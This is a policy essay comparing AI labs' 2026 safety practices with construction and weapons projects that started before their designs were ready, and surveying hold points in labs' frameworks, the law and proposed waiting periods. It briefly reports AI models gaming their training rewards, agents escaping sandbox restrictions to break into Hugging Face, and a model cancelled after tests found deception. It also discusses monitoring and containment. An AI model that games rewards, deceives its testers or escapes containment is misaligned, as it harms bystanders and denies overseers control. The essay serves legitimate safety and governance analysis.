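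| Date not given | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining a recent model |

Anthropic's February correction took little work because staff quickly noticed that a model was learning to game its rewards. They went back to a copy from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. At OpenAI, agents were finding ways around their restrictions from May until July, and dealing with the consequences took many weeks. The two faults were different, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Kenneth Cooper's argument that an error causes more rework the longer it goes undetected.

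Some of the items in the table are not rework. The labs would have had to pay for better sandboxes and more monitoring even if they had finished them before training, just as the Sydney Opera House would have needed its extra shafts on any schedule. Starting early added repeated training, interrupted runs, emergency repairs and harm to other companies.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to blame on training running ahead of safeguards. OpenAI could not have tested the model's honesty before training it, so even a very cautious lab might have had to discard it. Davis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, that OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further research. If so, it may have lost mainly the later stages of training.

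Outsiders cannot work out the total cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure, and in its August posts it set no date for restarting the largest run. It had not announced a release date for Astra before slowing it, so the length of that delay is unclear. Anthropic has withheld most records of its incidents to protect the organisations involved. Without this information, outsiders also cannot tell whether the labs saved any time overall by starting before their safeguards were ready.

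### Did the checks work?

On a favourable reading, both companies acted on warning signs. OpenAI had set a threshold for hacking ability in advance, and it slowed Astra when early evidence suggested the model might have reached it. It then cancelled a model it had planned to sell within weeks. Anthropic stopped all its tests of hacking ability on the day it began searching its records, before it knew how many incidents there were. By contrast, the people in charge of the Quebec Bridge and the V.C. Summer reactors carried on building after receiving serious warnings.

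But the measures most likely to have protected Hugging Face, including monitoring of these tests, stronger sandboxes and the 30-minute rule, came after the attack. OpenAI had seen warning signs since late May. Even some people in the industry who welcomed the pauses said the labs had acted too late. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote that next time the labs should slow down before losing control of a model (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

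The labs' pre-release checks delayed one model and stopped another in August and September. Their checks on training and internal testing were much weaker, and they added many of these only after the harm had occurred. Neither company could have shown that the July tests were safe to run, as a safety case would have required.

The release checks deserve only partial credit. OpenAI introduced new alignment tests with GPT-6 Astra in September, so the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 may have been only weeks old. The decisions were also largely voluntary. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its control over them, but Axios reports that it weakened that commitment in February, about six months before it paused some training anyway.

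More than 1,100 employees of four leading labs signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan on 2 September that any slowdown needed to be predictable and verifiable, and that the companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. OpenAI disclosed its second escape later that month.

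## Why do sponsors and AI labs go ahead anyway?

Sponsors and labs that start early usually know they are taking a risk. The premier of New South Wales knew that nobody had designed the roof of the Opera House, and OpenAI had a written framework for dangerous hacking ability before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Some of their reasons for going ahead would persuade an outsider with nothing to gain, while others make sense only for the people running the project.

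### The cost of waiting

A sponsor that borrows money pays interest before the project earns anything. A utility that has borrowed $5 billion at 6% for a half-built power station pays $300 million in interest for each year of delay, so it has a good reason to finish quickly. Interest is a weaker reason to start before the design is ready, because most of the money isn't borrowed until construction is under way. If the utility spends another six months on the drawings before it starts building, it loses six months of electricity sales but pays little interest. It pays much more if it starts at once and its crews then have to wait for drawings they can build from, as they did at V.C. Summer.

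An urgent threat is a better reason to go ahead. Glass describes how the US Army needed an escort for transport helicopters in Vietnam, so it tested a prototype of the Cobra helicopter gunship in September 1965, after only six months of development. It signed a production contract six months later and began deploying the Cobra in autumn 1967. Soldiers were already flying in the transports, so getting them an escort sooner had obvious value.

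The case for rushing the B-1B bomber was weaker. The Pentagon authorised production about three years before development tests were due to end, because officials wanted to quickly end what they saw as a period of American vulnerability. Several years later, engineers found serious faults in the equipment meant to jam Soviet radar, which made having the bomber early less valuable. Glass thinks overlapping development and production may have caused or worsened some of these faults.

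Weapons also go out of date. If an enemy will learn to defeat a new radar in year 12, delivering it in year 6 instead of year 8 gives the armed forces six years of use instead of four. After the Second World War, however, the American forces sometimes kept missiles such as the Terrier and the Sparrow in development for longer so that engineers could add the latest technology before production.

AI models go out of date much faster than school buildings. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If a model would lead the market for three months, its developer loses a third of that lead by delaying release for a month. The same delay shortens the useful life of a school that will stand for 60 years by less than 0.2%.

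Idle chips are expensive too, but a delayed release need not leave many idle. Suppose a lab pays $10 billion a year for its chips. Over 27 days, the length of OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra, they cost about $740 million. If the lab uses four-fifths of them to serve older models to customers, test safeguards or train something else, it wastes only about $150 million. OpenAI had plenty of such work in September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that about a week after Astra's release, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because it needed the capacity for existing ones.

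Much of what a lab loses by waiting goes to its competitors, so the public loses less than the lab does. If a customer who would have bought Astra in August buys a similar model from Anthropic, OpenAI loses the sale but the customer still gets the work done. Revenue is therefore a poor reason to expose other people to risk. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

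If all the labs delayed together, each would keep more of its customers than if it delayed alone, but the public would wait longer for whatever the new models can do, and that wait could matter. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, list scientific discovery, treatments for diseases and defence against cyberattacks among the benefits of AI, and call it imperative to keep building smarter systems.

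The need for defences against other AI systems is the closest counterpart to the Army's need for the Cobra. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called this need the strongest argument he saw for training much smarter models quickly, but added that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. His argument supports giving defenders a new model early, as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon. It gives less support to a general release, because attackers would get the model on the same day, and it does not justify training a model in a sandbox that may leak.

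### Spending that protects a project

Glass also describes some less admirable motives. Managers may choose overlap so that they are still in their jobs when the weapon reaches the armed forces. Contractors may support it because the government then commits production money sooner. A shorter programme also faces fewer reviews and fewer rounds of budget cuts. Glass sees this partly as an advantage, since arbitrary budget changes can disrupt a sound programme and raise its cost. However, fewer reviews also mean fewer chances to stop a programme that has serious problems.

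Contracts can strengthen these motives. In the 1960s the Pentagon began awarding single fixed-price contracts for both development and production, which encouraged contractors to hurry and to spend as little as possible on development. After trouble with the C-5 transport aircraft and other programmes, the Pentagon adopted a "fly before buy" policy in 1969. In 1977 the Defense Science Board complained that weapons were taking too long and again recommended more overlap between development and production.

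Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in a 2013 newspaper column that the first budget of a civic project is little more than a down payment, because nobody would approve anything if they knew the real cost. His advice was to "start digging a hole and make it so big" that the city has to find the money to fill it.

Understating a project's cost can work even on a perfectly rational city council. Suppose a bridge will be worth $1 billion to the city and will cost $1.5 billion, but its supporters say it will cost $800 million. The council approves it and learns the true cost after $600 million has been spent. Finishing will take another $900 million, which is less than the bridge is worth, so the council should carry on. The city ends up $500 million worse off than if it had never started, although each decision made sense on the figures available at the time.

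*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. The paper argued that honest errors would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters learned, but it found no improvement over 70 years. It concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, which means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval. Flyvbjerg's later work gives optimism bias a larger role, especially where political pressure is low. Planners with this bias believe their own hopeful forecasts.

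*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that selection can produce a pattern of low estimates even if nobody lies. Suppose 100 towns each consider building a school that would cost £20 million. Honest estimators put half of the schools at £16 million and half at £24 million, and only the towns with the lower estimate go ahead. Every school they build then costs 25% more than estimated.

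Early spending protects a project whether its sponsor is dishonest, optimistic or unlucky, because the truth comes out too late to matter. Only the dishonest sponsor intends this. The protection doesn't give anyone else a good reason to want an early start.

AI labs also spend heavily before they know what they will get, but this does less to deter them from cancelling a particular model than it does to deter sponsors from cancelling a tunnel. A data centre built for one model can run almost any other, whereas a half-dug tunnel has few other uses. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but reportedly kept a base model it could reuse.

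The pressure falls on the company as a whole instead. A lab that has agreed to pay for years of computing capacity can drop one model, but it can't easily stop selling models. Anthropic has also listed its shares on the stock market, as Mills mentions, so more people now have a financial interest in its growth. There is no public evidence that a lab has made such commitments to become impossible to stop, but they may partly have that effect.

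Optimism is easier to document, at least in one case. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, described his own in an open letter to researchers at the labs (Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). For years he played down colleagues' warnings, assuming that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning that let him keep doing work he loved.

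### Rivals who will not wait

Weapons programmes often race a rival whose progress they cannot see clearly. The Americans built the first atom bomb in three years, partly because they feared that Germany would get one first. German scientists were nowhere near a working bomb. A sponsor can therefore accept real risks to beat a rival who is far behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, where only the first one matters. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

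A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, but regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose none of *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If all choose the same safety level *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But a disaster also becomes 0.01 more likely if that team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), so teams choose that level, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when *μ* is 1.

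| Number of teams | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 88% | 75% | 50% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A larger *μ* makes it safer, because winning then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners. The teams take the most care when they know nothing about each other. If they can all see everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity *e*. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk of disaster, because taking more care would let its rival overtake it.

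These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, teams compete in one race with one winner, each team chooses its safety level once, and precautions always slow a team down. Real labs release many models and can change course after an accident, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026. Some precautions also improve the product, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. The model is more useful for explaining why teams that all dislike risk might still take a lot of it.

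Teams in that model cannot agree to stop, but *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a newer model in which firms can. If the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms become very unlikely to race forever. Stopping can also become self-enforcing if each firm can quickly detect that the other has started again. Knowledge about rivals is dangerous in the first model because a team can use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In the newer model, a firm can also use it to check that its rival has stopped.

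OpenAI's leaders make a practical version of the same argument. In their November post, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits so that cautious labs are not left behind, and said that the company's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman had told staff that month that OpenAI might coordinate a slowdown with other labs, but that rivals might refuse. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, also writes that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe (Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

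Outsiders cannot check how much the delay hurt OpenAI's competitive position. A short delay may do little harm, since OpenAI had more demand for Astra than it could easily serve about a week after releasing it late. Lost research time could matter more, particularly if labs use each model to help build the next.

Competition explains why labs hurry, but it is a weaker justification for hurrying. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, holding back may protect almost nobody. But a lab seldom knows that a rival is about to do this, and its own plans help make its rivals hurry. Each lab can truthfully say that the others would carry on without it, even if all of them would prefer to slow down.

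### What release can teach

Some faults appear only when people use the finished product, so the Pentagon can approve a small first batch of a weapon partly for testing. A law from the 1980s stops major programmes from exceeding low-rate production until the initial tests are complete. The Army might have learned just as much about the Sergeant York from far fewer than 146 guns.

OpenAI makes a similar argument for iterative deployment. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, theory alone cannot predict every future problem, so the company must test its systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory. OpenAI's own checks missed GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users, which lends the argument some support.

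Finding a fault can still take far fewer users than a general release would expose to it. Suppose a hypothetical fault harms one user in 10,000 each week. A trial with 1,000 users would have about a 10% chance of revealing it in the first week. A trial with 50,000 would have about a 99% chance and would harm about five people. A release to 100 million would also reveal the fault, but it would harm about 10,000 people that week. Wanting to learn from real use is therefore a good reason for a limited release but a weaker one for a general release.

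A limited trial misses some risks. Volunteers rarely include the criminals who will later try to misuse the model, and a week-long trial will not reveal harm that takes a year to appear. A general release would eventually reveal both problems, but only after they had done damage.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, had led the writing of safety reports for 12 of its launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he criticized the policy, writing that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he cited the Hugging Face break-in. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he also said that rushing from one launch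 to the next left too little room for care, and he wanted the labs to be as rigorous as nuclear plants.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This only partly answers Robinson, who was criticising the method of strengthening safeguards after each failure. But nuclear safety owes a good deal to failures such as the Windscale fire. The disagreement is about how bad a failure the public can be asked to accept for the sake of learning.

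It also matters who is harmed. People who disliked GPT-4o's flattery had at least chosen to use the model, and they could stop. Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's test. The model that did most of the damage there had never been released, so iterative deployment could not have revealed the danger in advance. Bengio has complained that humanity has become a guinea pig in a large experiment (Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*). This seems exaggerated for customers of an ordinary chatbot, but it fairly describes bystanders, who never agreed to the risk and may get nothing in return.

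### Can a careful lab do more good by staying in the race?

A lab that worries about AI can still argue that it should build the most advanced models. If it falls behind, a less careful company may take the lead, and the lab may lose the chance to study the strongest systems and some of its influence over how others build them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN in September 2026 that if his company moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology, which would also make a bad outcome more likely. 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes his remarks and those of a former employee who rejects the argument.

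That employee was Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on social media that neither company was acting responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts had 169 million views within days. A week later, Coxon said that even if the race were inevitable, it would be wrong to join it. He accused Anthropic of largely starting the latest race, towards AI that builds its own successors, because its leaders believed someone would. He said OpenAI had to drop its Sora video generator and other projects to keep up. He also thought Anthropic's leaders distrusted the Chinese and American governments too much to believe that negotiations could succeed.

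If Coxon is right about Sora, a careful lab can speed up the rivals it hopes to restrain. As a rough illustration, the race model with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 puts the risk of disaster at 33% with three teams and 50% with four. A fourth lab that joined for good reasons would have to more than offset that increase, perhaps by discovering and sharing better safeguards, a possibility the model leaves out. But Amodei's fear of the wrong people winning is a form of enmity, and in the model enmity leads teams to take fewer precautions.

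There is little evidence about Anthropic's influence on other labs. Nobody can observe what those labs would have done if Anthropic had never existed, so its leaders' argument is hard to confirm or refute.

The belief that someone will build superintelligence anyway has also become less firm. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that trying to stop it would be risky and difficult, because the cost of building it was falling and the number of builders was growing. They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime. By November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build it than lose human control, which assumes that not building it is possible.

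Anthropic's replies to Coxon were mild. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, said that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. Coxon and Anthropic agree about much of the danger but disagree about whether a worried company reduces it by continuing to build AI.

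Bengio put the same choice to individual employees in a letter of 8 October. He accepted that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is a real reason to stay. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicted with getting the next model ready to ship. He rejected the claims that America must beat China and that each company must win because only it would behave well. He thinks neither country and none of the companies is ready to build such AI safely. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit lab that wants to hire the people he is urging to leave, so he has an interest in persuading them.

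If enough of them took his advice, the labs could lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous test. Those who stay may find that objecting achieves little. Mills reported that several employees thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Coxon told *Time* that many former colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and were trying to do their own part of it as safely as they could.

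## What do rules and proposals require before training or release?

When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, he argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). Nuclear plants have hold points, which AI labs mostly lack. A hold point is a stage that work may not pass until a named body has accepted specified evidence. For example, a building inspector might have to accept drawings of every floor of a school before the contractor could pour its piles.

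### Hold points in nuclear power

A British nuclear operator writes separate safety reports before main construction, before radioactive material arrives and before routine operation. The site licence also lets the Office for Nuclear Regulation divide construction into stages and require the operator to get its consent before moving from one to the next. For example, the regulator gave a separate consent in 2018 for the concrete base of the first reactor at Hinkley Point C in Somerset.

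Companies usually ask the British regulators to assess a new reactor design before applying to build it at a particular site. In December 2011 the regulators gave Westinghouse's AP1000 only interim acceptance and listed 51 issues still to be resolved. Westinghouse did not clear them all until March 2017. By then American crews had spent several years building reactors of the same type at V.C. Summer, so two competent regulators had differed on how much had to be resolved before construction could start.

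The United States used to license reactors in two steps. A utility could get a construction permit with a preliminary design, but it needed an operating licence, based on the final design, before it could run the plant. The utility could therefore do much of the building before the design was final, but it carried the risk that objections would arise after it had spent the money. The Long Island Lighting Company spent more than $5 billion on its Shoreham plant. State and county officials then refused to help plan an evacuation, and the plant never went into commercial service.

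In 1989 the American regulator added another route, the combined licence. The utility settles the design first, then gets a single licence to build and operate the plant. Before loading fuel, it must show that the finished plant passes inspections and tests that it and the regulator agreed on in advance. Most of the argument therefore takes place while the design is still on paper and can be changed without rebuilding anything.

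The V.C. Summer nuclear project had combined licences, but its crews still received drawings they could not build from. The licences covered the design features that matter for safety and left the detailed construction drawings to the companies. A hold point catches only the gaps someone thought to ask about. It also delays the start of work, so some developers of new reactor types have gone back to the older licensing route. Kairos Power got a construction permit for a test reactor this way in December 2023.

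The nuclear rules clearly specify what the developer must finish and before which step, who can stop the work, and what happens if the evidence is incomplete. AI arrangements vary a good deal on these points.

### What the labs have promised

Most large AI companies have a written safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies twelve such policies, compares them, and finds that companies typically plan to evaluate their models during training and both before and after deployment.

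OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: making biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it could give a beginner with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon. It is Critical if it could help an expert create a new threat as bad as the most dangerous known pathogens, or carry out the whole process without human help.

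Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the capability threshold a model reaches determines when safeguards must be ready. At High, OpenAI must have suitable security during development and safeguards before deployment. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The 2025 framework did not yet specify what would be sufficient at Critical, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had done so.

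OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions. Nobody outside the company has a say. OpenAI can also respond to the race described in the previous section by relaxing its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its own protection stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk will not rise much.

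The framework did not fully cover the kind of testing in which the July accident happened. For a model with High hacking ability, it required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". A test such as ExploitGym is neither a release nor a large internal deployment. The requirement for security during development did apply, but it depended on a sandbox with flaws nobody knew about.

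The Critical threshold had its first real test a few weeks later, with Astra. OpenAI slowed the release and put its largest training run on hold, which is roughly what the framework required. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its safety rules that August. It had good reason to, since the old ones had just failed, but it was revising the rules while applying them, and it then judged for itself that the model could be released.

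Anthropic's promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind was the strictest on paper until the company weakened it in February 2026. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure but doesn't give enough detail to show that this was the main reason. Anthropic now relies more on periodic risk reports, in which it argues that the risk from its models is acceptable.

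Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he believes safe AI is possible and that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He gives no threshold or deadline for stopping and does not say what evidence would trigger it. More concretely, Anthropic has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They can check whether the company does what it says, but Amodei does not describe any power for them to stop a training run.

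Google DeepMind's policy comes closest to requiring a safety case by name. The September 2025 version requires a safety case review, done by Google's own reviewers, before the external launch of a model that reaches one of its "critical capability levels". The company extended the review to large-scale internal deployment for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

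OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes an earlier check. It says labs should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

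卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure in detail. The training team has to cover three subjects:

- **Alignment training.** The team looks for tasks that reward cheating and repairs them, and checks whether the model is recognising tests and changing its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Engineers secure both the sandbox and the research systems that it runs on, and testers keep attacking them to find holes.
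- **Monitoring.** The monitors have to catch the known kinds of misbehaviour, and staff must respond to serious alerts within a set time.

Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes up both in a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

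If nobody responds to a serious alert in time, for example because it arrives overnight, the run pauses automatically. Staff must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if they discover something that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

The vetoes are more useful if the people who hold them think independently. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If their judgements are unrelated, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If they read the same documents, trust the same colleagues and always reach the same conclusion, the chance is still 50%. The dissenting report should help, because it gives all three a second account of the risk.

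*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an earlier commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that several groups should have to sign off and that each should have an emergency stop. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the fatal launch in 1986 but could not veto it. It adds that such a system works if a company is committed to it and is easy to ignore otherwise. If the head of safety has a veto, a company may also choose someone relaxed for the job, when a cautious person without a veto might have spotted more problems.

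All the veto-holders work for OpenAI, and at least one of them is responsible for the research that the veto would stop. In the guidelines, OpenAI tries to offset this by making safety part of senior leaders' performance reviews and giving the board's safety committee access to the documents. The guidelines set out a serious hold point, but OpenAI can remove it at any time. The company said it was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to change them.

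### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

A signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report on each new model by the time it puts the model on the market, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the report isn't ready, the company can submit an interim version and may get up to 15 more working days. It can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to accept the report. Companies have a strong reason to do the work properly, because after release the European Commission can demand changes, restrict or recall a model, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15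 million, whichever is higher.

According to TensorFeed, California's Senate Bill 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on a new model no later than its release, so publishing a system card three weeks after release could now be illegal. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is less than a lab with a chip budget of $10 billion a year spends on chips in an hour.

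The Californian law requires a lab to keep the promises in its framework, but the lab decides what to promise. It can weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also has no procedure for blocking a release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of rules. It counts a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion as severe harm, whereas the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or costs of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. It also says it treats test scores as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users may find better ways to get results from it. For each model, it records why the risk is acceptable and what could make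 that reasoning fail.

But the document applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal use. It therefore probably would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

The American government has reviewed models before release mainly by agreement with developers. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute test their models early, but the agreements gave it no power to stop a launch. The government can also restrict models through export controls, as it did quickly in June 2026 with a directive that cut off two Anthropic models, but export rules do not specify in advance what evidence a developer will need.

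OpenAI and Anthropic both now say they want the law to require more. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's case for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. Amodei's more specific proposal is a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed firms would test the model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a procedure designed to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

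Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and thinks following the rules should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI (2026)*, another American proposal, borrows directly from nuclear regulation. Within six months, government scientists and security agencies would publish a common scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. Each lab now decides for itself what counts as dangerous and how much protection is enough, a weakness that a common scale would fix.

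The table puts the four questions to each arrangement. The last column shows who can change the answers.

| Arrangement | What must be ready, and before which step | Who can stop the work | If the evidence is incomplete | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear licence | Safety reports, before construction, commissioning and operation | The regulator | Work waits | Parliament and the regulator |
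| US combined licence | A settled design before construction; agreed tests before loading fuel | The regulator | Work waits | Congress and the regulator |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Safeguards, before deployment at High and during development at Critical | OpenAI's leaders | No deployment at High; development halts at Critical | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Safety documents, before a reinforcement learning run continues | Any of several senior leaders | A leader can veto the run; unanswered alerts pause it | OpenAI |
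| Anthropic's policy | Risk reports and reviews, at regular times and before some uses | Anthropic's leaders | Anthropic decides | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's policy | A safety case review, before launch and some internal use | Google's leaders | Google decides | Google |
| EU Act and Code | A model report, by the time of release | The company at first, the Commission afterwards | An interim report may do for 15 working days | EU institutions |
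| California's SB 53 | A published framework, and a report by the time of release | The company | The state can seek a fine | The legislature; each lab can rewrite its own framework |
| Amodei's proposed law | A risk assessment, when training or internal use begins | The government | The government could block the work | Congress |

Only the nuclear licences both bind the developer and require it to wait until an outsider accepts the evidence. The European and Californian rules are binding, but a lab can go ahead once it has filed its documents. The four lab documents are voluntary, except that Californian law can hold a company to its published framework until the company rewrites it.

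### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones. The aim is to slow "recursive self-improvement", in which each AI model helps to build a better successor. Anthropic says it will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

Anthropic's version would let staff use the model for other work from the first day and wouldn't prevent a release, so this isn't quite a minimum testing period before internal deployment. It isn't a hold point either, because a lab could comply by letting the two weeks pass without doing or proving anything.

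A date has the advantage of being easy to check. Nobody has to decide whether a safety argument is convincing, and a manager under pressure can't claim that 14 days have passed when they haven't. In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) thinks that even a two-week wait would break the tightest loop, in which a model immediately starts improving its successor.

Whether the wait is long enough depends on how long faults take to find. Suppose testers who haven't yet found a given fault are equally likely to find it on any day. The table shows the chance that they find it before the wait ends if faults like it take a month to find on average, and if they take seven months, which is about how long Anthropic took to find its January incident.

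| Length of wait | Fault that takes 30 days on average | Fault that takes 210 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37% | 6% |
| 60 days | 86% | 25% |
| 90 days | 95% | 35% |

A two-week wait would catch some of the easier faults and almost none of the harder ones. A ninety-day wait would catch many more but still miss most faults like those that took Anthropic seven months to catch. A longer wait also helps little if the company hasn't kept the records or paid for the testers.

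Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much waiting periods would slow AI progress. His group, the AI Futures Project, models how quickly AI might automate its own development. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model.

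Anthropic has delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because other research continues in the meantime, so the later run starts from better methods.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that a runaway process would need six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, which is little time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years. The waiting period therefore makes more sense as practice for a longer one, which is partly how Amodei presents it.

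### Thresholds shared between labs

Under OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits, the labs would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and no lab would pass a threshold before showing that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable.

If the labs kept to such an agreement, each would have less reason to fear that a careless rival would overtake it. They would all stop at the same threshold, so a lab would gain much less by reaching it first with poor safeguards.

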